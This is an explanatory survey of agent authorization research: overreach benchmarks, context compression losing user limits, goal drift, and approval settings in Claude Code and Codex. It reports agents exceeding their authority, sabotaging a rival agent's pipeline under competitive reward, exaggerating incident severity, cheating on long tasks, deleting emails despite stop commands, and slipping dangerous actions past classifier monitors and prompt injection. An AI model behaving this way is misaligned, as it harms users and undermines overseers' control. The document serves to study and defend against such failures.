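When authority is unclear, an agent can avoid both overreach and needless refusal by asking the user. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests this choice with 156 short scenarios, each containing an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. The scenarios include 48 matched pairs, each designed to vary one feature. For example, after an instruction to clean up generated files, the proposed action might be to move an image to the trash in one scenario and to delete it permanently in the other.

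Twelve pairs vary whether the user requested the action. For example, moving a meeting is clearly authorized if the user said to move it, but less clearly if she only asked for a review of her calendar. Without the request, all ten models were 78 to 100 percentage points less likely to choose to act.

Three human annotators were more permissive. Their votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%, and most of them still favored acting in 8 of the 12 cases without a request. People can therefore disagree about how much authority an instruction implies, so some violations in the Authorization Drift Benchmark might be actions that a real user would accept. A model wrote the benchmark's lists of unauthorized actions, and one person checked a sample of 20 tasks.

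Making the action irreversible reduced models' willingness to act by 17 to 63 points, and making the consequences of a mistake worse reduced it by 0 to 65 points. These estimates are less reliable because more than half of the pairs for these two features also differed in some other way.

Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked for permission less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, from 47.5% of judgments to 4.2% of runs. The cause of these drops is unclear because the tool version also hid the proposed action, changed the response format and never mentioned permission. But a developer who measures only a model's judgments may overestimate how often it will ask for permission in use.

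The problem mostly concerns implied limits. The three models tested made the correct choice in 97% to 100% of cases when it followed from a written rule. Asking also worked when the question was clear. When agents asked a simple permission question and received a plain "yes", they went ahead in 117 of 120 cases.

### Fixed permissions, different menus

The multi-agent experiments in *Permitted but Unauthorized* (November 2026) show that overreach can vary widely even when permissions stay the same. Two agents shared the same computers, and each had to release a program before a deadline. Each had written authority over its own pipeline, but the system also let it cancel or restart the other agent's. The study counts an action as overreach only if it changes something that belongs to the other agent, so reading the other's data does not count.

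The main experiment varied three things: whether the agents competed for reward, whether the prompt listed the action against the other agent as an option, and whether it stated what that action would achieve. When they competed, an agent with score S₁ received

50 + (S₁ − S₂) ÷ 2

where S₂ was the other agent's score. Lowering the other's score by 100 points was therefore worth as much as raising its own by 100. The table shows the number of runs with an overreach, out of 52 in each listed condition. Each unlisted row combines two conditions, for 104 runs per model.

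| Reward | Action against the other agent | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Unlisted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed, effect unstated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed, effect stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Unlisted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Competitive | Listed, effect unstated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Listed, effect stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

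The tool for acting on the other agent's pipeline was available in every run, but no agent overreached unless the prompt listed the action. An agent may not consider everything it is able to do, so permission scope is an incomplete measure of its opportunity to overreach. The absence of overreach is somewhat less certain for GLM-5, which returned no text in about a third of its calls in two of the conditions where the prompt did not list the action.

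Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did not overreach in any of 100 runs across this and a second environment. Under one of the same conditions in the second environment, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overreached in nine runs out of ten. The newer models' written reasons mostly concerned harm and fairness, and only about 28% mentioned ownership or assigned scope. These models may therefore be less restrained when overreach is harmless, which AuthorizationBench found to be about as common as harmful overreach. Opus 5.5 also showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested.

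In the second environment, a queue of security incidents, the study also tested software that blocks any action on an incident assigned to the other agent. Without the block, Claude Sonnet 4.5 overreached in 27 of 40 runs, and the other agent missed an avoidable deadline in 15. DeepSeek V3.2 overreached in 24 runs, and the other agent missed an avoidable deadline in 14. With the block, all four counts fell to zero.

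The software allowed an agent to exaggerate the severity of its own incident to get priority, because that action was within the agent's assignment. When a model instead of this software checked the agents' actions, one such exaggeration caused the other agent to miss its deadline. Making P equal to D prevents overreach, but an agent can still do harm through actions within D.

### Which results form a curve?

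Only the SudoBench results resemble a dose-response curve, and the dose is the amount of information about authority, not permission scope. Even these amounts don't form a single scale, because author labels and lists of permitted actions are different kinds of information, and either can be the middle step between having neither and having both.

| Source | What changes | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
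| Zhang and colleagues | Pressure, stakes, model, harness, reasoning effort | One point on permission scope |
| Cao and colleagues | Model and harness | One point on permission scope |
| Siu and colleagues | Information about authority | A short curve for information |
| Zhao and Lin | Whether the request is authorized | Two points on delegated authority |
| Pochampally | Whether the user requested the action | Two points on delegated authority, for judgments only |
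| *Permitted but Unauthorized*, main experiment | Reward and presentation of the action | One point on permission scope |
| *Permitted but Unauthorized*, blocking test | Whether the system allows actions outside the assignment | Two points on permission scope |

The blocking test comes closest to varying permission scope. The study treats permissions as fixed, but software that rejects an action narrows what the system lets an agent do. The design guaranteed that overreach would fall to zero, so the informative result is the fall in missed deadlines.

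A full curve would require at least one more step between these extremes. Nadia could, for example, permit archiving, then trashing, then permanent deletion. The prompt would have to treat the new actions the same way at every step, because just listing an already permitted action raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's overreach from 0 to 20 of 52 runs.

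## Length of unattended work

The length of an agent's work can mean how long the task would take a skilled person, how long the agent runs, or how much time passes before a human looks at what it has done. These can differ widely. Nadia might need two full days to sort 6,000 messages, while her agent does it in an hour. If she reads its trajectories only on Fridays, a mistake in Saturday's run can go unnoticed for six days.

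Less frequent human checks can increase harm even if the agent misbehaves no more often. If an error is equally likely at any moment, it goes unnoticed on average for half the interval between checks, which is half a day with daily checks and three and a half days with weekly ones. An agent that keeps deleting the wrong messages does more damage the longer nobody notices. Longer runs may also make an agent more likely to misbehave, but most experiments on this vary the number of steps or the amount of text in a run, not how often a human checks.

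### METR's time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined METR's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. They timed people with relevant expertise on each task, then compared those times with the models' success rates.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. From 2019 through 2025, the time horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

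The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. Cotra, who works at METR, estimates a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the tests then in use had few very long tasks and the model had nearly exhausted them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans moved the doubling time by less than 10%. A systematic error in those human times, however, could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

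Multiplying the human time by the same factor does not always raise the difficulty by the same amount either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for an AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

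A model with a 27-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks of that length, and the horizon measures whether the model succeeds, not whether it stays within its limits. It therefore doesn't show that anyone could safely leave an agent alone for 27 hours. It also doesn't mean that the agent runs for that long. The horizon matters here because as it grows, people can hand over longer jobs, which usually mean longer runs.

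### Instructions lost in compression

Besides giving an agent more opportunities to misbehave, a longer run can cause it to lose the instructions it started with.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, its context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a run nears the limit, the harness usually has the model summarize the work so far, discards the full record and continues from the summary. This is context compression, often called compaction. If the summary omits a rule that appears nowhere else, the agent no longer has it.

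This appears to have happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta. In posts on X, Yue described telling an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compression, and by her account the agent lost the instruction and began deleting emails. From her phone, she told it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and stopped it. She had noticed the problem while it was happening, so more frequent checks would not have helped much without a working stop command.

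Confirming Yue's explanation would take many runs of the same task rather than one, with the instruction kept in some summaries and removed from others. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Missing Boundary*, using five models in a simulated environment. In one task, the agent had to sort a mailbox without authority to delete messages. They varied whether the summary kept the agent's limits, whether the system made a forbidden action available, and how urgent the task was. Every task also had an authorized solution. The table shows how often agents carried out a forbidden action in the main experiment, with 300 runs in each cell.

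| What the agent could see | Forbidden action unavailable | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Its limits | 0% | 9.3% |
| A summary without its limits | 0% | 55.0% |

Urgency mattered less. Among runs with the limits missing and the action available, it raised the rate from 49% to 61%.

Ying and colleagues then ran agents on four other tasks with either the full record, a summary that kept the user's limits, or a summary that left them out. Agents committed no violations in 100 runs with the full record or in 100 runs with the summary that kept the limits, but they committed violations in 87% of runs with the summary that left them out. Compression alone caused no violations in this test. The violations count as misbehavior because the user's limits still applied, but they are weak evidence about whether the model tends to break rules it can see.

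Ying and colleagues removed the limits on purpose, so their results show what can happen when limits are lost but not how often that occurs. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, had models write the summaries themselves. Each run began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and ended with a request that would break it. Seven models never broke the rule when they could see the full record. After the record was summarized once, they broke it in 30% of runs, from none for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

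Chen also checked 81 of the summaries with three other models as judges. The rule was still in 18 of them, and none of those runs had a violation. It was missing from the other 63, and 40% of those runs had a violation.

Harsher compression had a larger effect. As Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. This result relates violations to the amount of compression rather than to the length of the run.

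The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. In a test with three models, compression raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user, but had no effect when the rule was in the system prompt, which the harness kept. Company-specific rules were also much more vulnerable than general safety norms, such as keeping customers' personal data private, which models tend to follow without a reminder. No such norm supports Nadia's instruction not to delete messages, because deleting old mail is normally harmless.

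### Compression on real long tasks

Chen's runs were short, and the summaries were deliberately brief. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied runs that can last for hours and produce hundreds of thousands of tokens. In one benchmark, agents had up to six hours to rebuild an existing program. The rules required an original implementation and prohibited copying the existing program or using the internet.

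On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, even though the harness prompted the model to keep any lasting constraints. A rule missing from one summary could not reappear in the next. Some of the increase may come from a changing mix of models, since they compressed at different rates and only some runs reached thirty compressions. The models also differed greatly in how many rules they omitted, with Claude Opus 4.6 averaging 0.51 per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex averaging 2.73.

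Task scores would not have revealed the loss. Salle and colleagues set the harness to compress at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The GPT models' runs had 15 to 28 compressions at the lowest setting and two or fewer at the highest, but the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed. The agents could reread their files to see what they had built, but the rules were not in those files.

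Agents often lost the rules during long runs, but this did not explain why they started cheating. In the runs where agents broke the rules, they began before the first compression. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may instead cause the loss, because an agent that is already cheating has little reason to repeat the rule in its summary.

They also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compression. The summaries that followed kept 81% of these instructions, losing 6% of those about what to build and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues cite another benchmark in which side constraints, such as waiting for confirmation before deleting emails, survived about 17% of the time. That benchmark mostly used open models and simulated compression by cutting runs off at 100,000 tokens. The wide gap between the two results suggests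 that the risk depends heavily on the model, the harness and the kind of instruction.

An agent may also follow a rule less reliably as a conversation grows, even if the rule is still in the record. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) measured compliance at different points in long conversations. Eight models' compliance with instructions to do something stayed at or near 100%, but their compliance with a ban on bullet points declined. A formatting rule is a poor stand-in for a ban on deleting files, although Shen and colleagues found a similar problem with safety rules that users did not repeat.

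Chen tested the effect of length alone and found that GLM-5.1 committed no violations with an uncompressed record of 5,900 tokens. That record is far too short to rule out an effect in runs a hundred times as long.

### Repeated failure

An agent also has more time to get stuck in a longer run. Yang and colleagues found that agents turned to over-privileged tools more often after weaker tools had failed, so the number of failures may matter more than the number of steps.

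In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied persistence, the tendency to keep working until a task is complete. Developers encourage persistence because it improves performance on long tasks, and the harness can also encourage it. In one of Salle and colleagues' benchmarks, whenever an agent replied without using a tool, the harness sent a message instructing it to take the next step and stating that it had plenty of time left.

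Lee and colleagues gave four models long operations tasks that they could not finish without breaking a documented rule. Persistence raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3%. The rate stayed high when the user was silent, agreed with everything or expressed trust in the agent. It fell back to about 29% only when the user asked for the basis of each action before allowing the next one. A user who approves everything may therefore do little more to prevent violations than an absent one.

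The tasks exaggerate the danger of persistence in ordinary work because an agent could complete them only by breaking a rule. Where an authorized solution exists, persistence might help the agent find it. The experiment also varied persistence rather than run length. To measure the effect of length, an evaluator could use tasks with an authorized solution and vary how many attempts fail before that solution works.

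### Drift from the original goal

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested it in a stock-trading simulation where each step was one quarter. They told the agent that its overall goal was to reduce a portfolio's carbon emissions, but to pursue profit first until the fund reached a certain size. This phase lasted up to 64 steps. They then measured whether the agent returned to the overall goal during the next 10 steps.

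Drift increased with the length of the first phase for every model. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were more likely to keep their old profitable stocks than to buy more of them, so much of the drift came from a failure to act.

To test whether length itself caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless text of the same length. Drift was much lower in almost every case. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of replaced replies. This suggests that agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier behavior, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

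Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with newer models. They measured drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) ÷ T

where A is the money in stocks that fit the goal, M is the money in stocks that do not, and T is the total budget. If the agent invests everything, this equals the share of the money in the wrong stocks. Every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at or near zero for 30 steps, despite messages urging it to change course. For these models, 30 steps of pressure produced no meaningful rise at all.

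The result changed when the newer models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. In the version with a temporary goal, recovery also depended on the length of the inherited record. After a 16-step first phase, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently returned to the right goal within the 10 steps measured, but after 32 steps only GPT-5.1 did.

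Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. After inheriting a bad record, GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the model already held. But the main finding agrees with Tian and colleagues, who found that even a correct earlier action could lead an agent into a later violation. A long record may reinforce an agent's earlier behavior, whether good or bad.

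These simulations are short compared with a job of several hours. Menon and colleagues also cite *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which tests how well agents follow a complex goal over a long period. It found large differences between models, so one model's drift curve is a poor guide to another's.

### Agents left without a task

If time alone led agents to seek more power, the tendency might appear when they have no task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six models from four companies a memory and a way to message a human operator, and told them in the prompt that they could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of 10 cycles, and the final response of each cycle became a note for the next.

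In seven of the 18 runs, the agents built projects, such as a new algorithm inspired by ant colonies. In four runs they experimented on themselves, for example by trying to predict their own next action. In the other seven they wrote about their own nature. No agent asked for more capabilities, complained about its tools or tried to continue past the end of its session. Some of the agents that built projects treated their constraints as obstacles, but they got around them by changing topic or recording errors to fix later.

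This is limited evidence against the idea that unattended agents quickly start to seek more power. No such request occurred in 18 independent runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 15% at the 95% confidence level. The runs were short, the models date from 2025, and the agents could not act on anything outside the experiment. Szeider's agents also had no job to finish, so they faced none of the pressure that led to violations in Lee and colleagues' tests.

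### Does the risk per step grow?

The violation rate, meaning the share of runs with at least one violation, can only stay the same or rise as runs get longer, because later steps cannot undo a violation. The risk per step is more useful. It is the chance that a run with no violations so far will have its first at a given step, and it can rise, stay flat or fall while the overall rate keeps rising.

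The invented figures below show why the difference matters. All three agents have a violation rate of about 10% after 300 steps. The last column shows the effect of replacing one 300-step run with three 100-step runs, assuming each new run resets the risk.

| Risk per step | Steps 1–100 | Steps 101–200 | Steps 201–300 | One run of 300 steps | Three runs of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1% | 3% | 6% | 10% | 3% |
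| Stays flat | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 10% | 10% |
| Falls | 6% | 3% | 1% | 10% | 17% |

Shorter runs greatly reduce the risk from the agent whose risk grows during a run, but they increase the risk from the agent whose risk falls, because they repeat its most dangerous stage, the start, three times.

The experiments suggest that the timing of misbehavior depends on its kind. Agents often collect too much data early in a run, and the cheating that Salle and colleagues observed also began early. In the newer models, goal drift stayed near zero for 30 steps. Risk can rise after a tool call fails or context compression drops a rule. These results fit a risk that jumps at particular events better than one that climbs steadily with time. If so, a short run with several failures could be more dangerous than a long run without any.

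Ordinary logs can easily make risk appear to fall over time when no agent has changed. In the earlier example of 100 offices, half the agents never break a rule and the other half have a 0.4% chance of breaking one at each opportunity, so the average risk starts at 0.2%. After 500 opportunities, most of the risky agents have already broken a rule, and the average risk among agents with clean records is only about 0.05%, three quarters lower than at the start.

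Runs that end early can also make violations per action a misleading measure. *MetaAct* (2026), a study of agents in simulated environments, compared versions of an agent with and without enforced limits on its actions. In one environment, the version without limits often stopped soon after an error and took 220 actions in 20 runs, while versions with limits took 625. The extra actions alone would lower the number of violations per action, so *MetaAct* uses the share of runs with a violation as its main measure in that environment.

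Better data would record the step at which each violation occurs. *HINTBench* (2026) asks a model to read a trajectory and list the numbered messages where the agent broke a constraint, including any action outside the scope the user authorized. Evaluators would also need to record the opportunities the agent passed up, every failed call, and every compression.

The clearest test would place the same opportunity to break a rule at a random point in each run, such as step 10, 100 or 1,000. Nadia could put an unwanted but protected message at different places in copies of her mailbox and see whether the agent deletes it more often when it comes late. She could repeat the test with her instruction restated just before the message. If the late violations disappeared, the likely cause would be a lost or neglected instruction. To study the effect of the time before a human looks, she would have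 to randomly vary when she checks while keeping run length the same.

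## Approval settings in deployed agents

Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, offer approval settings that range from asking the user about most actions to asking about almost none. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced a middle option, in which a second model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. By November, this was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes*.

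### One command at four settings

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository. Some branches are on the developer's computer, and others are on a server she shares with colleagues. The agent finds several old branches on the server and proposes a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar request, adapted from the company's log of internal incidents.

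In Manual mode, Claude Code shows the user the proposed action and waits for an answer before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. The user can reduce the number of prompts by writing "allow" rules for particular commands, which then run without a prompt. A "deny" rule blocks a command in every mode.

Codex works in a sandbox by default. OpenAI's *Sandbox* treats sandboxing and approval as separate controls. The sandbox holds the user's real project files, not copies, and Codex can edit them and run routine commands there without asking. Deleting branches from the server requires network access, which is outside the sandbox, so Codex stops and asks. The developer gets the same question as in Manual mode, but she has answered fewer questions before it.

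With automatic approval, another model reviews the command. Anthropic expects its auto mode to block this command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the developer may have meant only the branches on her own computer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar option in Codex that sends approval requests to a reviewer model instead of a person. After a denial, Codex receives the reason and an instruction to find a materially safer route or ask the user.

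With no checks, an agent's commands run immediately. Claude Code's bypass mode keeps only a few safeguards, such as a prompt before a command that would delete the user's home folder. Anthropic recommends this mode only for isolated environments.

| Setting | Claude Code | Codex | What happens to the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Manual mode | "Untrusted" policy, which exempts a set of trusted commands | Waits for the developer |
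| Sandbox | Optional, alongside other modes | Default | Waits for the developer, because it needs the network |
| Automatic approval | Auto mode | Auto-review | Goes to a second model |
| No checks | Bypass mode | Full access | Runs immediately |

A sandbox narrows the agent's permission scope until someone approves an exception. Automatic approval mainly lengthens the time the agent runs unattended, since it no longer waits for a person. In Codex, automatic approval doesn't change the sandbox, as OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") confirms. In Claude Code, auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Comparing Manual and auto mode therefore measures the combined effect of changing the agent's instructions and changing the approver.

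### How auto mode decides

Claude Code takes each proposed action through a fixed order of checks:

1. The user's own allow and deny rules apply first. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules, such as one for every Python command, because they would let almost anything skip the later checks.
2. Actions that only read, and most edits to files in the project folder, go ahead.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, a model that either allows or blocks the action.

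The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a single yes-or-no answer, under instructions to err toward blocking. If it chooses to block the action, it examines the action again and reasons step by step before making the final decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of most commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into approving something, and the results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. This leaves the classifier with less information about what a command will affect. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent supplies a job number, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the number in a search or made it up.

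The classifier also considers limits the user states in conversation, such as not deploying anything before she has reviewed it. But it rereads these limits from the conversation at every check, so they can be lost when the context is compressed. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, manual approval prompts return. In a run with nobody to prompt, the action stays blocked but the agent keeps working.

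Anthropic tested an early version, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier, on three sets of actions. One set, the "overeager" actions, contains real cases in which Claude went beyond what an employee had authorized while trying to help.

| Test set | Number of actions | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
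| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it more than doubles the share of dangerous actions that get through. The 17% figure is also imprecise because it represents about nine of 52 actions. The true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

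In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized by the user. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager cases. This figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's result because the test cases differ. The reviewer also receives more information than Claude Code's classifier, including command results.

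Trębacz and colleagues also illustrate how much combining a sandbox with a reviewer reduces interruptions. Of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way forward after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720. They warn that the reviewer never examines actions inside the sandbox, and that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless.

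### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to prompts after approving many of them. Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in an earlier Anthropic count and 97% in a later one, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They were much more critical of the plans Claude presented for approval, rejecting 39%.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of user fatigue. If 97% of proposed actions are fine, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them. Codex's reviewer, which does not get tired, approves about 99% of the actions it examines. People may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design.

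A controlled study provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it never ran anything dangerous. The testers knew they were part of an evaluation but not which behavior it measured. They rejected 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The table gives the full breakdown, calculated from the published counts.

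| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode allowed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six, so asking these testers about every allowed command would have added almost nothing.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but testers who approve without reading may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue cannot explain why testers missed about 83% near the start. The testers had none of their own work at risk, and developers might read more carefully when a command could destroy their own database.

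The study also measured only whether testers paid attention, because anyone who read the commands could see they were dangerous. The testers could not use what a real user knows about her own request, such as which branches belong to her colleagues.

Frequent approval prompts can also lead people to bypass them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. Since a Python command can do almost anything, these users had given up much of the protection of approval even though it was nominally still on.

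### Outside tests and criticism

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. The test used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, with ten attempts at each.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded with automatic approval | Attacks that succeeded with no checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, recent Claude models | 0% | 0.09% |
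| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The zero success rate for attacks in auto mode is impressive, but it is weak evidence of auto mode's contribution because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. Attacks on Codex succeeded more often, and their success rate was about 70% lower with Auto-review than with full access. The reviewer may not account for all of that difference, because full access also removes the sandbox. The test left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser tools, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

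Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks that Apollo had kept secret from Anthropic.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, and he asks for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. As a hard case, he describes a third-party package whose ordinary-looking setup instructions lead the agent to run a second, malicious package. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this and would rather limit the data and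 tools an agent can reach.

An independent test in November was less favorable to automatic approval. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, such as canceling jobs and deleting old files. Claude Code's automatic checker approved 54% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority, Codex's approved 93%, and Qwen Code's approved 80%.

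Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that the checkers could not see, because it appeared in neither the request nor the results of earlier commands. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files in a range of tickets. The benchmark allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not mention ownership. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the permitted scope and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

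| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Same, with scope stated | Authorized actions blocked, original request | Same, with scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's starting rate here is higher than 54% because its checker gave different answers when it judged the same 24 actions again. Stating the scope still reduced both kinds of error in every product. Stronger models from the same companies did not reliably help. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Claude Code's misses fell only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict, which the product treats as a block.

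Some errors remained when the checker was told the scope. In one such round, Codex's checker gave 30 actions a low authorization rating and a medium risk rating, then approved 16 of them. Its stated reasons usually mentioned that the action was reversible or small. A checker that weighs authorization against risk in this way will tend to approve harmless actions that the agent was not authorized to take.

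The most effective step was telling the agents the scope of each task. When they redid all the tasks with this information, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. However, the scope statements came from the benchmark's answer key, and an ordinary user might not think to mention every limit.

### How much freedom people give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studies approval in ordinary use. It draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and Anthropic's public API, which thousands of customers use to run their own agents on Claude. The Claude Code data follows whole sessions, but people use that product overwhelmingly for programming. The API data covers more kinds of work, but the researchers could analyze only individual tool calls. Claude classified the records because privacy constraints prevented the researchers from reading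 them.

In one study of Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. The study came out a month before auto mode, so these sessions did not have auto mode's classifier.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. Anthropic interprets the two trends to mean that new users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

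The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it larger tasks. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, as many new users joined.

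Anthropic had Claude score 998,481 tool calls from the API from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy, then averaged the scores for groups of similar calls. Most calls were low-risk. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 and 7.7. Few groups scored high on both, and many of the riskiest appeared to be security tests.

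About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved. The 73% figure is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 calls in the sample. A small share of actions could account for most of the harm, as with Nadia's deleted contract.

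### Why users' choices hide the effect

Interruptions could have risen for either of two reasons even if removing approval did not change Claude Code's behavior. First, users choose their own setting, and experienced users may also choose harder tasks. Second, a user in Manual mode can reject a bad action at the prompt, but a user who has turned off the prompts has to interrupt.

Self-selection also complicates Anthropic's strongest evidence from real use. In May and June 2026, the company examined sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

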